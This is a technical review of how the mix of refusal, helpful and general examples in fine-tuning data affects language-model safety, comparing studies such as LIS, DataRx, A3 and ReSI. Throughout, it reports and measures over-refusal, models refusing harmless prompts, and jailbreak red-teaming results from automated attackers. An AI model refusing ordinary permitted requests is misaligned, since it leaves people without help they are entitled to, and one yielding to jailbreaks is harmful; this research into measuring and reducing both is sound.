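Much later work builds on an experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, and trained three base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the combined data. The safety prompts were harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset, reworded as commands, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, most of them refusals.

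Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture) brought a large improvement without lowering scores on general tests. With 2,000 safety examples (9.1%), however, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts.

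The safety data contained no borderline benign prompts, and 20,000 ordinary instructions did not make up for their absence. Models trained on safety data phrased as questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on safety data phrased as commands. The number of refusals in the training data and their share of it rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also did not test jailbreaks.

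*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the recipe on newer base models with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B refused over 90% of harmful prompts, but also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Both rates rose as training continued, so the number of training steps matters as well as the number of examples. Partway through training, Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing even an ordinary prompt, such as one about how hurricanes form.

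### Three failed attempts with preference pairs

Menezes and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they chose their data mixture, including what failed. Their model, Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, has 1.72 billion parameters and works in Brazilian Portuguese. After SFT on 291,223 instruction examples, it refused only 1% to 3% of harmful prompts.

The team tried DPO three times over two generations of the model. The first attempt used preference pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset and over-optimised without making the model safer. For the second, the model wrote both answers in each pair, and training favoured a good refusal over the harmful answer the model had given. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusal higher in almost every pair, but it refused none of 16 new harmful prompts when generating freely.

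The DPO formula suggests how this can happen. The training log reports a reward for the preferred answer:

$$r^+=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y^+|x)}$$

The average reward reached 0.85 with β = 0.1, which means that the whole refusal became about 4,900 times more probable than before (*e*^8.5). Spread evenly over a refusal of 40 tokens, this increase makes each token only about 24% more probable. If the first word of the refusal had a probability of 1%, it would rise to 1.24%, and the model would still almost always start to comply. Menezes and colleagues similarly explain that DPO's training measure compares two complete answers, while behaviour depends on the first token the model chooses.

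The third attempt used about 28,400 pairs made by others and also failed to make the model safer, so a large number of pairs did not guarantee safety. These appear to be the pairs in the recipe of *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), another Portuguese project, which lists 28,437 pairs, 29.1% of them in its "harmful" subsets. A 1.5-billion-parameter Tucano 2 model refused 70.6% of harmful prompts in the Manacá tests, but it builds on a Qwen model with far more pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

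### How extra refusals produced an over-refuser

SFT on a small safety mixture worked, although DPO had not. The table shows three versions and their results on 16 harmful and 34 harmless test prompts. The "helpful" examples answer harmless requests, some on sensitive subjects.

| Version | Refusals | Helpful | General | General share | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
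| 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| 3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 50.2% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| 4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The shares follow from the counts. Version 2 has 200 general examples out of 1,884, and version 4 has 1,700 out of 3,519. (The paper prints 48.7% for version 3, but its counts give 50.2%.)

Before version 2, general data made up about 49% of the mixture. The team then expanded the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, which yielded 1,539 refusals, but left the general data at 200 examples. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. Keeping general data at 49% of the mixture would have taken about 1,600 general examples.

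A change in shares can do this even if the model becomes no worse at recognising harm. Take the earlier picture of a single refusal threshold. Suppose harmful requests score *d* higher than harmless ones on average, and training places the threshold where a refusal and an answer are equally likely in the training data. The threshold is then

$$t=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{\text{number of examples answered}}{\text{number of examples refused}}$$

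Version 2 has 345 answers and 1,539 refusals. With *d* = 2, the threshold is 0.25, and the predicted refusal rates are 96% for harmful requests and 40% for harmless ones. Version 4 has the same number of refusals but 1,980 answers, which raises the threshold to 1.13 and lowers the predicted rates to 81% for harmful requests and 13% for harmless ones. The match with the measured rates is partly luck, because the formula treats all harmless examples alike, although most general instructions are much easier to recognise as harmless than borderline prompts. The formula does explain how the same 1,539 refusals could cause over-refusal in one mixture but not in the other.

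Version 3 still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. For version 4, the team raised the number of helpful examples to 280, partly by repeating good answers about crises. Wrong refusals fell from eight to four, although the share of general data hardly changed. The targeted examples may have helped, but a difference of four prompts could also be due to chance.

### A scan from 10% to 60% general data

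Menezes and colleagues then kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples fixed and trained six models, raising the share of general data from 10% to 60% of the mixture in 10-point steps. The table shows five of them. The numbers of general examples are calculated from these shares, and the over-refusal rate at 30% is calculated from a combined score in the paper.

| General share | General examples | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
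|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 202 | 100% | 32.4% |
| 30% | 780 | 100% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 1,213 | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 1,819 | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 2,729 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The paper identifies 40% to 50% as the best range and recommends 40%, but any share from 30% to 60% could be the best. The fall in over-refusal from 11 prompts at 10% to three at 40% is fairly convincing. The upper limit of 50% is not convincing, because over-refusal rises by only two prompts between 50% and 60%, and version 4, whose mixture was almost the same as the 50% model's, also refused four of the 34. On the paper's combined score, a form of F1, the 60% model scores 90.9 and the 50% model 90.7.

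The safety results are even less precise because they rest on only 16 prompts per model. Each point comes from one training run of one small model. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the range exploratory. As the share of general examples rose, their number grew more than thirteenfold and the whole training set more than doubled. The improvement could therefore come from the higher share or the additional data, although Menezes and colleagues describe the scan as isolating a single variable.

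Version 4 scored lower on IFEval-PT, a Portuguese test of constraint following, than the model did before safety training. The share of prompts on which it met every constraint under the strict rule fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. All the published scores of this kind are multiples of 1/36, which implies that the test has 36 prompts and that version 4 met every constraint on two fewer of them. Scores fell on all four of the test's measures, so the decline may be real, but its size is very uncertain. The paper gives no IFEval-PT scores for the scan, so it can't show whether more general data would have prevented the decline.

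### 2,400 examples against 262,000

Li and colleagues tested more closely spaced quantities of data for their dataset, Less is Safer (LIS), which pairs harmful prompts with safe answers and borderline benign prompts with helpful answers.

To find varied harmful prompts, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's hidden states into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to one subject or pattern. They compared how often each feature *j* was active in safety data and in general data:

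$$\text{score}(j)=\log\frac{p_{\text{safety}}}{1-p_{\text{safety}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{general}}}{1-p_{\text{general}}}$$

A feature that is active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts scores about 3. Every feature with a positive score counts as safety-related. The method then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety-related features per word. Dividing by length keeps it from favoring long jailbreaks over short requests.

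In one test, the rate of unsafe answers to one set of jailbreaks fell to 10.0% with 1,200 prompts chosen this way from an existing dataset, compared with 19.7% with 1,200 random prompts. Li and colleagues give no over-refusal rates for this test, so part of the difference may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

They started from a Llama 3.1 base model trained on Alpaca and added 600 to 1,800 harmful prompts with no harmless ones. Unsafe answers on their validation prompts fell from 2.75% to 1.00% at 1,000 examples and 0.70% at 1,800, while over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. They then combined three quantities of harmful prompts with five quantities of borderline benign ones. Each cell in the table below gives the share of harmful prompts answered unsafely, followed by the share of harmless prompts refused.

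| Harmful examples | 600 benign | 800 benign | 1,000 benign | 1,200 benign | 1,400 benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.90% / 3.2% | 1.95% / 2.0% | 1.55% / 2.2% | 1.60% / 1.2% | 1.50% / 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 1.45% / 4.0% | 1.45% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 2.8% | 1.10% / 1.4% | 1.20% / 1.8% |
| 1,400 | 1.15% / 5.0% | 1.10% / 2.4% | 1.10% / 4.2% | 1.10% / 2.0% | 1.05% / 1.6% |

The first 600 benign prompts accounted for most of the drop in over-refusal. Adding them to 1,200 harmful prompts cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 4.0%, and adding another 600 cut it to 1.4%. The rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%.

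Li and colleagues chose 1,200 harmful and 1,200 benign examples. That combination is on the Pareto frontier, but so are 1,000 harmful with 1,400 benign and 1,400 of each. The validation set has 500 harmless prompts, so refusal rates of 1.4% and 1.0% differ by two prompts. The grid results support using roughly equal numbers of each kind, but they don't establish an exact ratio. The validation prompts came from the same sources as the training data, and on five other over-refusal tests the finished model refused an average of 27.7% of harmless prompts.

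Li and colleagues then compared LIS with WildJailbreak, which is about a hundred times larger, by training copies of the same Alpaca-trained Llama model with the same settings. In the table, the unsafe rate is the average of six measures, the five middle columns show the share of harmless prompts refused on each test, and F1 combines safety and helpfulness.

| Training data | Unsafe | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | EvoRefuse | PHTest | F1 |
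|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2,400 | 4.4% | 34.8% | 13.7% | 10.5% | 51.9% | 27.7% | 82.3% |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 55.2% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 48.7% | 47.9% | 33.0% | 79.4% |

LIS has the highest F1 and clearly produces the safest model of the three. But the LIS model refuses more than five times as many harmless XSTest prompts as the model trained on all of WildJailbreak. The two models' average over-refusal rates are almost equal (27.7% and 28.5%) because LIS does much better on FalseReject, whose prompts are similar in style to LIS's training prompts. Without FalseReject in the average, WildJailbreak has the higher F1, at 82.4% to 79.5%. On Qwen3.5-9B, LIS still leads without FalseReject, at 86.1% to 83.8%.

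The comparison also leaves out general data. Li and colleagues trained on WildJailbreak alone, whereas the models in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* learned from WildJailbreak and general data together. This isolates the effect of the safety data but doesn't show how well WildJailbreak works in its usual mix with general data. LIS contains no general data either. When Li and colleagues trained a finished Llama 3.1 model on it, accuracy fell by about 2 points on both MMLU and school maths. They did not test constraint following.

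### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Developers who fine-tune a finished model for a particular task can mix in safety examples to help it keep refusing harmful requests. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples per run. The safety examples came from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, and were chosen either at random or with the paper's own selection method, also called DataRx. The table shows the average attack success rate over the seven tasks.

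| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

A random 1% of BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama's attack success rate, while the same amount of selected Aegis data cut it by almost four fifths. The random BeaverTails examples left the rate at about 14% after training on translation, but raised it from 16.5% to 79.2% after training on a set of commonsense puzzles.

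DataRx prioritizes prompts where the model's own answer most needs correcting. It scores each answer by how much closer its hidden state is to typical refusals than to typical harmful answers, averaged over all layers. It then subtracts the score of the model's own answer from that of the dataset's answer. If the dataset's refusal scores 0.3 and the model's harmful answer scores −0.2, the difference is 0.5, and the example ranks high. If the model already refuses and scores 0.28, the difference is only 0.02.

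Much of the gap between random and selected BeaverTails examples probably arises because random selection doesn't filter out unsafe answers. BeaverTails includes both safe and unsafe answers, labelled by people, so a random sample can teach the model to comply with harmful requests. DataRx selects only from harmful prompts paired with refusals. Two other methods in the comparison apply the same filter and then choose examples by type of harm. The attack success rate on Llama was 27.9% and 31.1% with these methods, so filtering seems to account for about two thirds of DataRx's advantage over random selection. With either method, Llama was still less safe than with no safety data.

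Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data while training on school maths. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A little Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The researchers suggest that the models overfitted to the few kinds of harm in the examples, but they did not test this. Models with lower attack success rates generally refused more prompts on XSTest.

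### What open recipes use

Few developers publish their full data counts, but *Olmo 3* does for both its ordinary Instruct models and its Think models, which reason before they answer. The table gives the shares of safety and constraint-following prompts at each stage. The Think SFT shares are based on counts for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Stage | Prompts | Safety | Constraint following |
|---|---|---|---|
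| Instruct, SFT | 2,152,112 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Instruct, DPO | 259,922 | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | None listed | 22.1% |
| Think, SFT | 2,268,468 | 4.0% | 15.8% |
| Think, DPO | 200,000 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | None listed | 28.8% |

The share of refusals is lower than the share of safety data, because the safety data include many harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. A safety share of about 5% does not guarantee a particular result. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 89.5 on Olmo's safety tests and the Think model scored 65.8, even though both were trained on roughly 100,000 safety prompts. The Instruct model had an advantage because its training started from the Think model after SFT.

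The Olmo team chose its SFT mixture by adding up to 100,000 examples of one kind to a base of 100,000 and measuring the change in scores. In the Instruct experiments, safety data lowered the IFEval score from 61.7 to 56.0. Maths data lowered it to 54.0 and code to 57.3, while constraint-following data raised it to 74.1. The loss from safety data therefore seems to come at least partly from diluting the other data rather than from anything specific to refusals. In the Think experiments, where the base contained only reasoning data, safety examples raised the score from 35.7 to 40.9.

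Other recipes differ widely. *Tucano 2 Cool* lists no separate safety category in its SFT data, while the research recipe in *Safety Mid-Training* uses 5,000 safety and 5,000 general examples. Tucano 2 also measures shares in tokens, while the others count examples. If refusals average 50 tokens and general answers 500, a mixture with equal numbers of each is 50% refusals by example but only 9% by token. When training weights every token equally, the 9% figure better describes the refusals' weight in training.

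The overall share of each kind of data can also hide an imbalance among prompts of the same form. Neuwinger and colleagues noticed that short commands in their safety data, such as "Write..." or "Explain...", were almost always paired with refusals. They added harmless requests in the same form so that a model would not learn to refuse a request just because it was a short command.

### Count, share or quality?

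In one of the LIS comparisons, which held other factors roughly constant, using eight times as much data made almost no difference to safety or over-refusal. Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, which contains only harmful prompts, and then on all 19,000. Unsafe answers fell from 2.3% to 2.0% and over-refusal from 52.1% to 49.2%.

They also varied the share at a fixed total of 2,400 examples:

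| Harmful prompts in the mixture | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| All | 2.1% | 56.5% |

Reducing the share of harmful prompts from 100% to 50% lowered over-refusal by 29 points and safety by about 2 points. The share of harmful prompts therefore matters much more here than the number of examples, but only when the harmless examples are of the right kind. In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, the model became over-cautious even though over 90% of the data was harmless.

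The quality of the safety examples explains the results best. In the DataRx experiments, with count and share both fixed, Llama's attack success rate ranged from 4.3% to 59.2%, depending on which safety examples were used. The share of refusals is the second most important factor, mainly because it affects over-refusal, and the absolute count matters least once a model has seen about 1,000 good refusals. Models may need more examples to handle disguised requests. Going from 2,400 WildJailbreak examples to all 262,000 reduced the Llama model's unsafe answers from 17.7% to 10.8%, although Qwen3.5-9B stayed at about 10%. This ranking covers only safety and over-refusal, because none of these studies varied the amount of safety data while tracking constraint following at each step.

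## How can a mixture be fitted to one model's weaknesses?

No single mixture suits every model, so a developer must find the right one by experiment. The usual procedure is to measure the model's profile, find the behaviour that fails, change the part of the mixture that should repair it, train again and repeat every measurement. Menezes and colleagues did this by hand, adding first general data and then more helpful answers to their mixture. In 2026, three research teams gave the work to AI agents.

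### Changing one part at a time

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of jailbreaks, refuses 4% of harmless prompts and meets every constraint in 80% of requests. Jailbreak resistance is the obvious weakness, so the developer adds jailbreaks with safe answers to the training mixture. The model then gives harmful answers to only 5% of jailbreaks, but it refuses 15% of harmless prompts. The developer keeps the jailbreaks, adds harmless prompts written in the same style and changes nothing else. If over-refusal then falls, the new prompts are the likely reason. If the developer had also halved the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, either change could explain the improvement.

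Each trial should start from the same model, because training a failed version further would mix the effect of the new data with the damage from the old data.

This approach can miss good combinations, because the best amount of one kind of data may depend on the amount of another. But testing every combination soon requires training many models. Li and colleagues trained 15 models to test every combination of three quantities of harmful prompts and five of benign ones. Testing four quantities of general data as well would have required 60.

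### A3: a mixture built from one failure

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent, developed in the Anthropic Fellows Program, that builds and tunes a mixture to correct a single failure. The agent starts from one prompt that drew a bad answer from the target model and hypothesizes what kind of prompt causes the failure. It then varies the subject or structure, making at most two changes at a time, to find out how far the failure extends.

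For each hypothesis, A3 generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 benign counterparts that keep the same pattern but replace the harmful part. Before proposing a new hypothesis, the agent receives data on how often the model failed on earlier ones and how often it refused their benign counterparts. Ten cycles with five or six hypotheses each produce about 1,000 to 1,200 harmful prompts and as many benign ones.

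About 70% of this material goes into training and 20% into validation. The remaining 10% is a harder test set, built from hypotheses that differ from those in the training data.

A second agent then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, using earlier results to choose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the share of general data and the weight of each hypothesis. The target model wrote the answers in the general data before the safety training. The agent looks for the version with the lowest over-refusal rate among those that fail on fewer than 5% of harmful prompts and lose no more than 1% on capability tests.

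Zhang and colleagues tested A3 mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B, using three kinds of failure: agreeing with a user's false statements, taking sides on political questions, and answering jailbreaks that combine several simpler techniques. For comparison, they trained the model on fixed mixes of 15% general and 85% generated data, with harmful prompts making up 10% to 90% of the generated data. They report that A3 outperformed these mixes on its targeted safety tests.

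Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method of choosing data for the jailbreaks, which generated ten times as many prompts as needed and kept the tenth that drew the worst answers. The resulting model still failed on 19% of the harmful validation prompts and 12.7% of those in the harder test, well above the 5% target. They attribute A3's advantage to its adaptive choice of prompts and its reweighting of the data. The comparison changed both, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The test prompts also came from A3's generator, which probably favoured A3.

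Outside tests cover only the other two failures. On an existing test of agreement with users, the failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, changed by half a point, but their error margins of about 2.5 points are too wide to confirm that any loss was under 1%. The study did not measure constraint following.

The same settings can have very different effects on another model. Applying the fixed mix and settings chosen for Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this collapse by giving 85% of the Llama mixture to general data, but that left little room for data targeting the model's weaknesses, and its rate of agreement with false statements fell by only a little over 2 points. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding safety data to a model's main instruction tuning instead of training a finished model further.

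### ReSI's acceptance rule

ReSI (recursive safety improvement) repeats the procedure in rounds, with a fixed rule for accepting a new model. At the start of each round, three automated attackers rewrite harmful requests from WildJailbreak's training set and try them on the current model. ReSI builds training data from the attacks that succeed.

Short pilot runs then test each source of attacks with each available training method. By default, a pilot uses 512 successful attacks and no general data. The two combinations that reduce attack success most are used for full training, with all the successful attacks from their source. GPT-4o, as the research agent, suggests changes, while ordinary software runs the training and applies the rule.

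Zheng and colleagues require three inequalities to hold, with all scores in percentage points:

$$\text{ASR}(M_{new})<\text{ASR}(M_t)$$

$$\text{BC}(M_{new})\ge\text{BC}(M_0)-3$$

$$\text{IF}(M_{new})\ge\text{IF}(M_0)-3$$

*M*₀ is the original model, *M*ₜ is the model at the start of the current round, and *M*_new is the candidate. BC, or benign compliance, is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that a model answers fully. IF is the share of individual IFEval constraints that a model meets under the loose rule.

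The first inequality compares the candidate with the current model, so every accepted round must improve safety. The other two compare it with the original model, which stops small losses from adding up across rounds. Suppose the limit is a three-point loss and the original model answers 96% of harmless prompts. If the first round lowers this to 94%, the second round's candidate must still answer at least 93%. A three-point limit for each round would have allowed 91%.

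If several candidates pass, ReSI keeps the one with the greatest safety gain and begins another round. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

The rule only accepts candidates that lower attack success, so one that fixed a model's over-refusal but left attack success unchanged would fail the first inequality. A developer with an over-cautious model would need a rule that requires benign compliance to rise and allows only a small rise in attack success and a small drop in instruction following.

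### The repair for each failure

When a candidate fails, ReSI changes the part of the recipe linked to that failure and trains again. It allows up to three revisions after each initial trial.

| Failure | Repair |
|---|---|
| Attack success falls too little | Add successful attacks from another source, starting with at most two sources |
| Benign compliance falls by more than three points | Write one benign counterpart for each harmful prompt, and sample the benign prompts at two or three times the weight |
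| Instruction following falls by more than three points | Make 15% or 20% of the mixture general data, or halve the learning rate or the number of training steps |

If there are equal numbers of harmful prompts and benign counterparts, giving the benign prompts a weight of two makes them two thirds of the sampled safety data, and a weight of three makes them three quarters.

Extra weight on benign prompts can reduce safety. With *d* = 2 and equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers, the earlier threshold formula predicts refusal rates of 84% for harmful requests and 16% for harmless ones. Doubling the weight of the helpful answers lowers these rates to 74% and 9%. Close counterparts could offset some of this loss in safety by helping the model separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

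The third repair uses general data from Dolci, the Olmo 3 project's instruction dataset, with its safety examples removed. For general data to make up 20% of the mixture, there must be 250 general examples for every 1,000 safety examples. In each trial, ReSI changes either the share of general data or one training setting. It adds no general data during reinforcement learning, so only the gentler training settings are available at that stage.

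A successful SFT model can also be trained further with reinforcement learning. The model earns a reward on a harmful prompt if its answer is safe enough, and on a harmless prompt only if its answer is both safe and fully helpful. A failed SFT model can also go on to reinforcement learning if it improved safety by at least five points and lost no more than six on either of the other behaviours.

The second round of the Qwen search used this route. After SFT on 4,092 examples, the model met every constraint in 46 of 50 validation prompts, compared with 49 for the original, so ReSI rejected it. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the count rose to 48, and the success rate of an attack on the model's written reasoning fell from 26% to 4%. ReSI accepted this version.

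### Ministral from start to finish

Ministral began as the least safe of the four models, giving harmful answers to 85% of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks. ReSI accepted two rounds of training for Ministral. The table shows the stages that led to the final model.

| Stage | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, part 1 | 11,463 | 5,730 | SFT |
| First round, part 2 | 2,244 | 2,244 | Reinforcement learning |
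| Second round | 544 | 544 | Reinforcement learning |

In its first stage, ReSI combined original WildJailbreak prompts with prompts from one attacker. It trained the model to criticise answers and judge whether they were safe, rather than simply to refuse. The harmful share of the data then fell from two thirds to one half. In the second stage, ReSI switched to a different attacker and repeated 484 earlier examples to help the model retain what it had learned.

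Attack success fell to 2.6% on WildJailbreak and from 53.5% to 3.0% on HarmBench. The success rate of an adaptive multi-turn attack fell from 100% to 27.7%. Performance declined modestly on the behaviours that the rule protects. Ministral answered seven fewer of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and met every constraint in 15 fewer of IFEval's 541 prompts.

It lost more on abilities outside the rule. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro. The lack of general data in the listed stages may have contributed, although Qwen's recipe also had none and its science score rose by 3 points.

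### Four models and two baselines

Zheng and colleagues compared ReSI with A3 and with *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other by reinforcement learning. They could not use MAGIC on Safin because the software for that model does not support reinforcement learning. In the table, lower is better in the four attack columns and higher is better in the last two. Brackets show the change from the original model in percentage points.

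| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | HarmBench ASR | Reasoning attack ASR | Multi-turn attack ASR | XSTest answered | IFEval prompts met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | A3 | 4.55% | 0.50% | 40% | 64.2% | 91.6% (−4.4) | 93.2% (+0.7) |
| | MAGIC | 0.40% | 0.25% | 32% | 17.0% | 92.0% (−4.0) | 92.1% (−0.4) |
| | ReSI | 0.45% | 0.00% | 4% | 17.0% | 98.8% (+2.8) | 90.2% (−2.2) |
| Ministral | A3 | 20.35% | 6.50% | 76% | 95.6% | 90.4% (−5.6) | 73.2% (−7.4) |
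| | MAGIC | 8.85% | 4.75% | 60% | 78.6% | 83.6% (−12.4) | 71.7% (−8.9) |
| | ReSI | 2.60% | 3.00% | 18% | 27.7% | 93.2% (−2.8) | 77.8% (−2.8) |
| DeepSeek | A3 | 1.70% | 4.25% | 20% | 57.2% | 92.4% (−4.0) | 91.3% (−3.3) |
| | MAGIC | 20.70% | 30.25% | 94% | 97.5% | 97.2% (+0.8) | 91.1% (−3.5) |
| | ReSI | 0.70% | 2.00% | 0% | 37.7% | 98.4% (+2.0) | 91.3% (−3.3) |
| Safin | A3 | 0.70% | 1.00% | 24% | 58.5% | 84.8% (−3.6) | 80.6% (−5.0) |
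| | ReSI | 0.35% | 0.25% | 6% | 43.4% | 85.6% (−2.8) | 84.3% (−1.3) |

ReSI scores best or ties for best in almost every comparison on safety and over-refusal. On jailbreaks against Qwen, MAGIC beats it by only one prompt in 2,000. ReSI's advantage is largest for Ministral, where it leads on all six measures.

Instruction following is the weakest part of the result. ReSI lowered the IFEval score of all four models, and its Qwen model scored lower than either baseline. Each drop could be due to chance, but the average drop of 2.4 points slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 2 points. DeepSeek lost 3.3 points on whole prompts, which would exceed the three-point limit, but it passes because the limit applies to individual constraints, on which it lost 2.1 points.

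Safin's over-refusal, already one of its main weaknesses, got worse. The number of harmless prompts it did not fully answer rose from 29 to 36.

The baselines support the case for fitting data and training to each model. MAGIC protected Qwen and Ministral better than A3 did, but it barely changed DeepSeek's vulnerability to the multi-turn attack, while A3 worked much better on that model. ReSI's recipes also differed widely:

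| Model | Accepted rounds | Harmful share, first stage | Harmful share, last stage | General data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 78% | 52% | None |
| Ministral | 2 | 67% | 50% | None |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 65% | 28% | 20% |
| Safin | 1 | 47% | 47% | 15% |

DeepSeek and Safin were trained only with SFT, on paired harmful and benign prompts along with general data. Qwen and Ministral were also trained with reinforcement learning. By DeepSeek's last round, benign prompts made up 65% of its safety data, close to the two thirds that a weight of two would give.

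These comparisons don't prove that fitting the mixture caused ReSI's advantage. ReSI's search covered several attackers, several training methods and many trials, whereas each baseline used one general approach. A direct test would train Ministral with DeepSeek's recipe and DeepSeek with Ministral's. If each model did better with its own recipe, the benefit would come from fitting the mixture to the model.

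### Small panels and reused prompts

ReSI checks benign compliance on only 50 prompts, so its three-point limit, equal to 1.5 prompts, allows a candidate to answer at most one fewer than the original model. Suppose the original answers 48 of the 50. A candidate that answers 96% of such prompts in general would still fail about 14% of the time by chance, while one that answers only 90% would pass about 25% of the time. The more candidates ReSI tries, the more likely it is to accept one that passes by chance.

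The instruction-following check has a similar problem. Fifty IFEval prompts contain about 75 constraints, so a difference of three points is roughly two constraints. The safety check normally uses 128 jailbreaks, and a candidate can pass it by resisting one more jailbreak than the current model does.

A developer would need much larger panels to enforce these limits reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 93% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 900 prompts per model. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% in the share of prompts where a model meets every constraint would take about 2,900 prompts per model, more than five times the size of IFEval. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt could reduce these numbers.

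Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some validation prompts for XSTest, IFEval and the attack on written reasoning also appear in the final tests. For the reasoning attack, both sets have 50 requests, so the overlap may be complete. The paper presents this attack as absent from training, but the researchers used it to help choose the winning versions. In the Qwen search, the pilots' XSTest scores of 99.2% and 99.6% are possible with 250 prompts but not with 50 or 100, which suggests that those runs used the entire final test.

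The multi-turn attack gives better evidence because ReSI did not use it for training or selection. Its average success rate across the four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. However, the same GPT-4o judge selected the training attacks and scored the final tests, and the reward in reinforcement learning used its five-point scale. Only the top score counts as a successful attack, so an answer with clearly prohibited content can score 4 and count as a failed attack if it does not fully meet the request.

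Every result comes from a single training run, so variation between runs could explain the small gaps between methods, such as 3.00% versus 4.75% for Ministral on HarmBench. It is much less likely to explain Ministral's 51-point advantage over MAGIC on the multi-turn attack.

XSTest also contains no harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so it can miss a model's refusal to answer them. In *MAGIC*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained without the contest between attacker and defender answered 96.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 90.8%, but its answer rate on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks fell from 99.2% to 51.2%. The model trained with the full method answered 95.6% of the jailbreak-like prompts, though 28.1% of WildJailbreak's attacks still succeeded against it. Testing ReSI's models on such harmless prompts would show whether their resistance depends on recognising harm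 or the style of an attack.

### Automated researchers and the cost of refusing more

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader search in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, using agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that could change the training method as well as the data. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each trial had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

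For jailbreaks, the agents trained Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The study measures progress on each test as the share of the gap to a perfect score that training closes:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

A model that resisted 40% of attacks before training and 80% afterwards would have closed 67% of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across several tests, so a method that fails to improve the model's result on even one test scores zero.

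The best jailbreak method closed 67% of the gap on tests drawn from HarmBench and a similar benchmark. It also improved the model's score on StrongREJECT, which the agents never saw. The best of seven ideas from experienced human researchers closed 10% of the gap, and the agents passed 10% after 14.5 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts.

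Chen and colleagues say general capability was preserved, but the constraint-following results do not support this. The winning methods lowered the IFEval score for all ten failures, and the jailbreak method lowered it by between 9.5 and 12 points. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With 200 prompts, this check can miss a fall of up to 11 to 13 points. A direct test of the difference would be more sensitive, since a fall of about 9 points from a score near 65% is already unlikely to be chance. ReSI set a much tighter limit but used too few prompts to enforce it.

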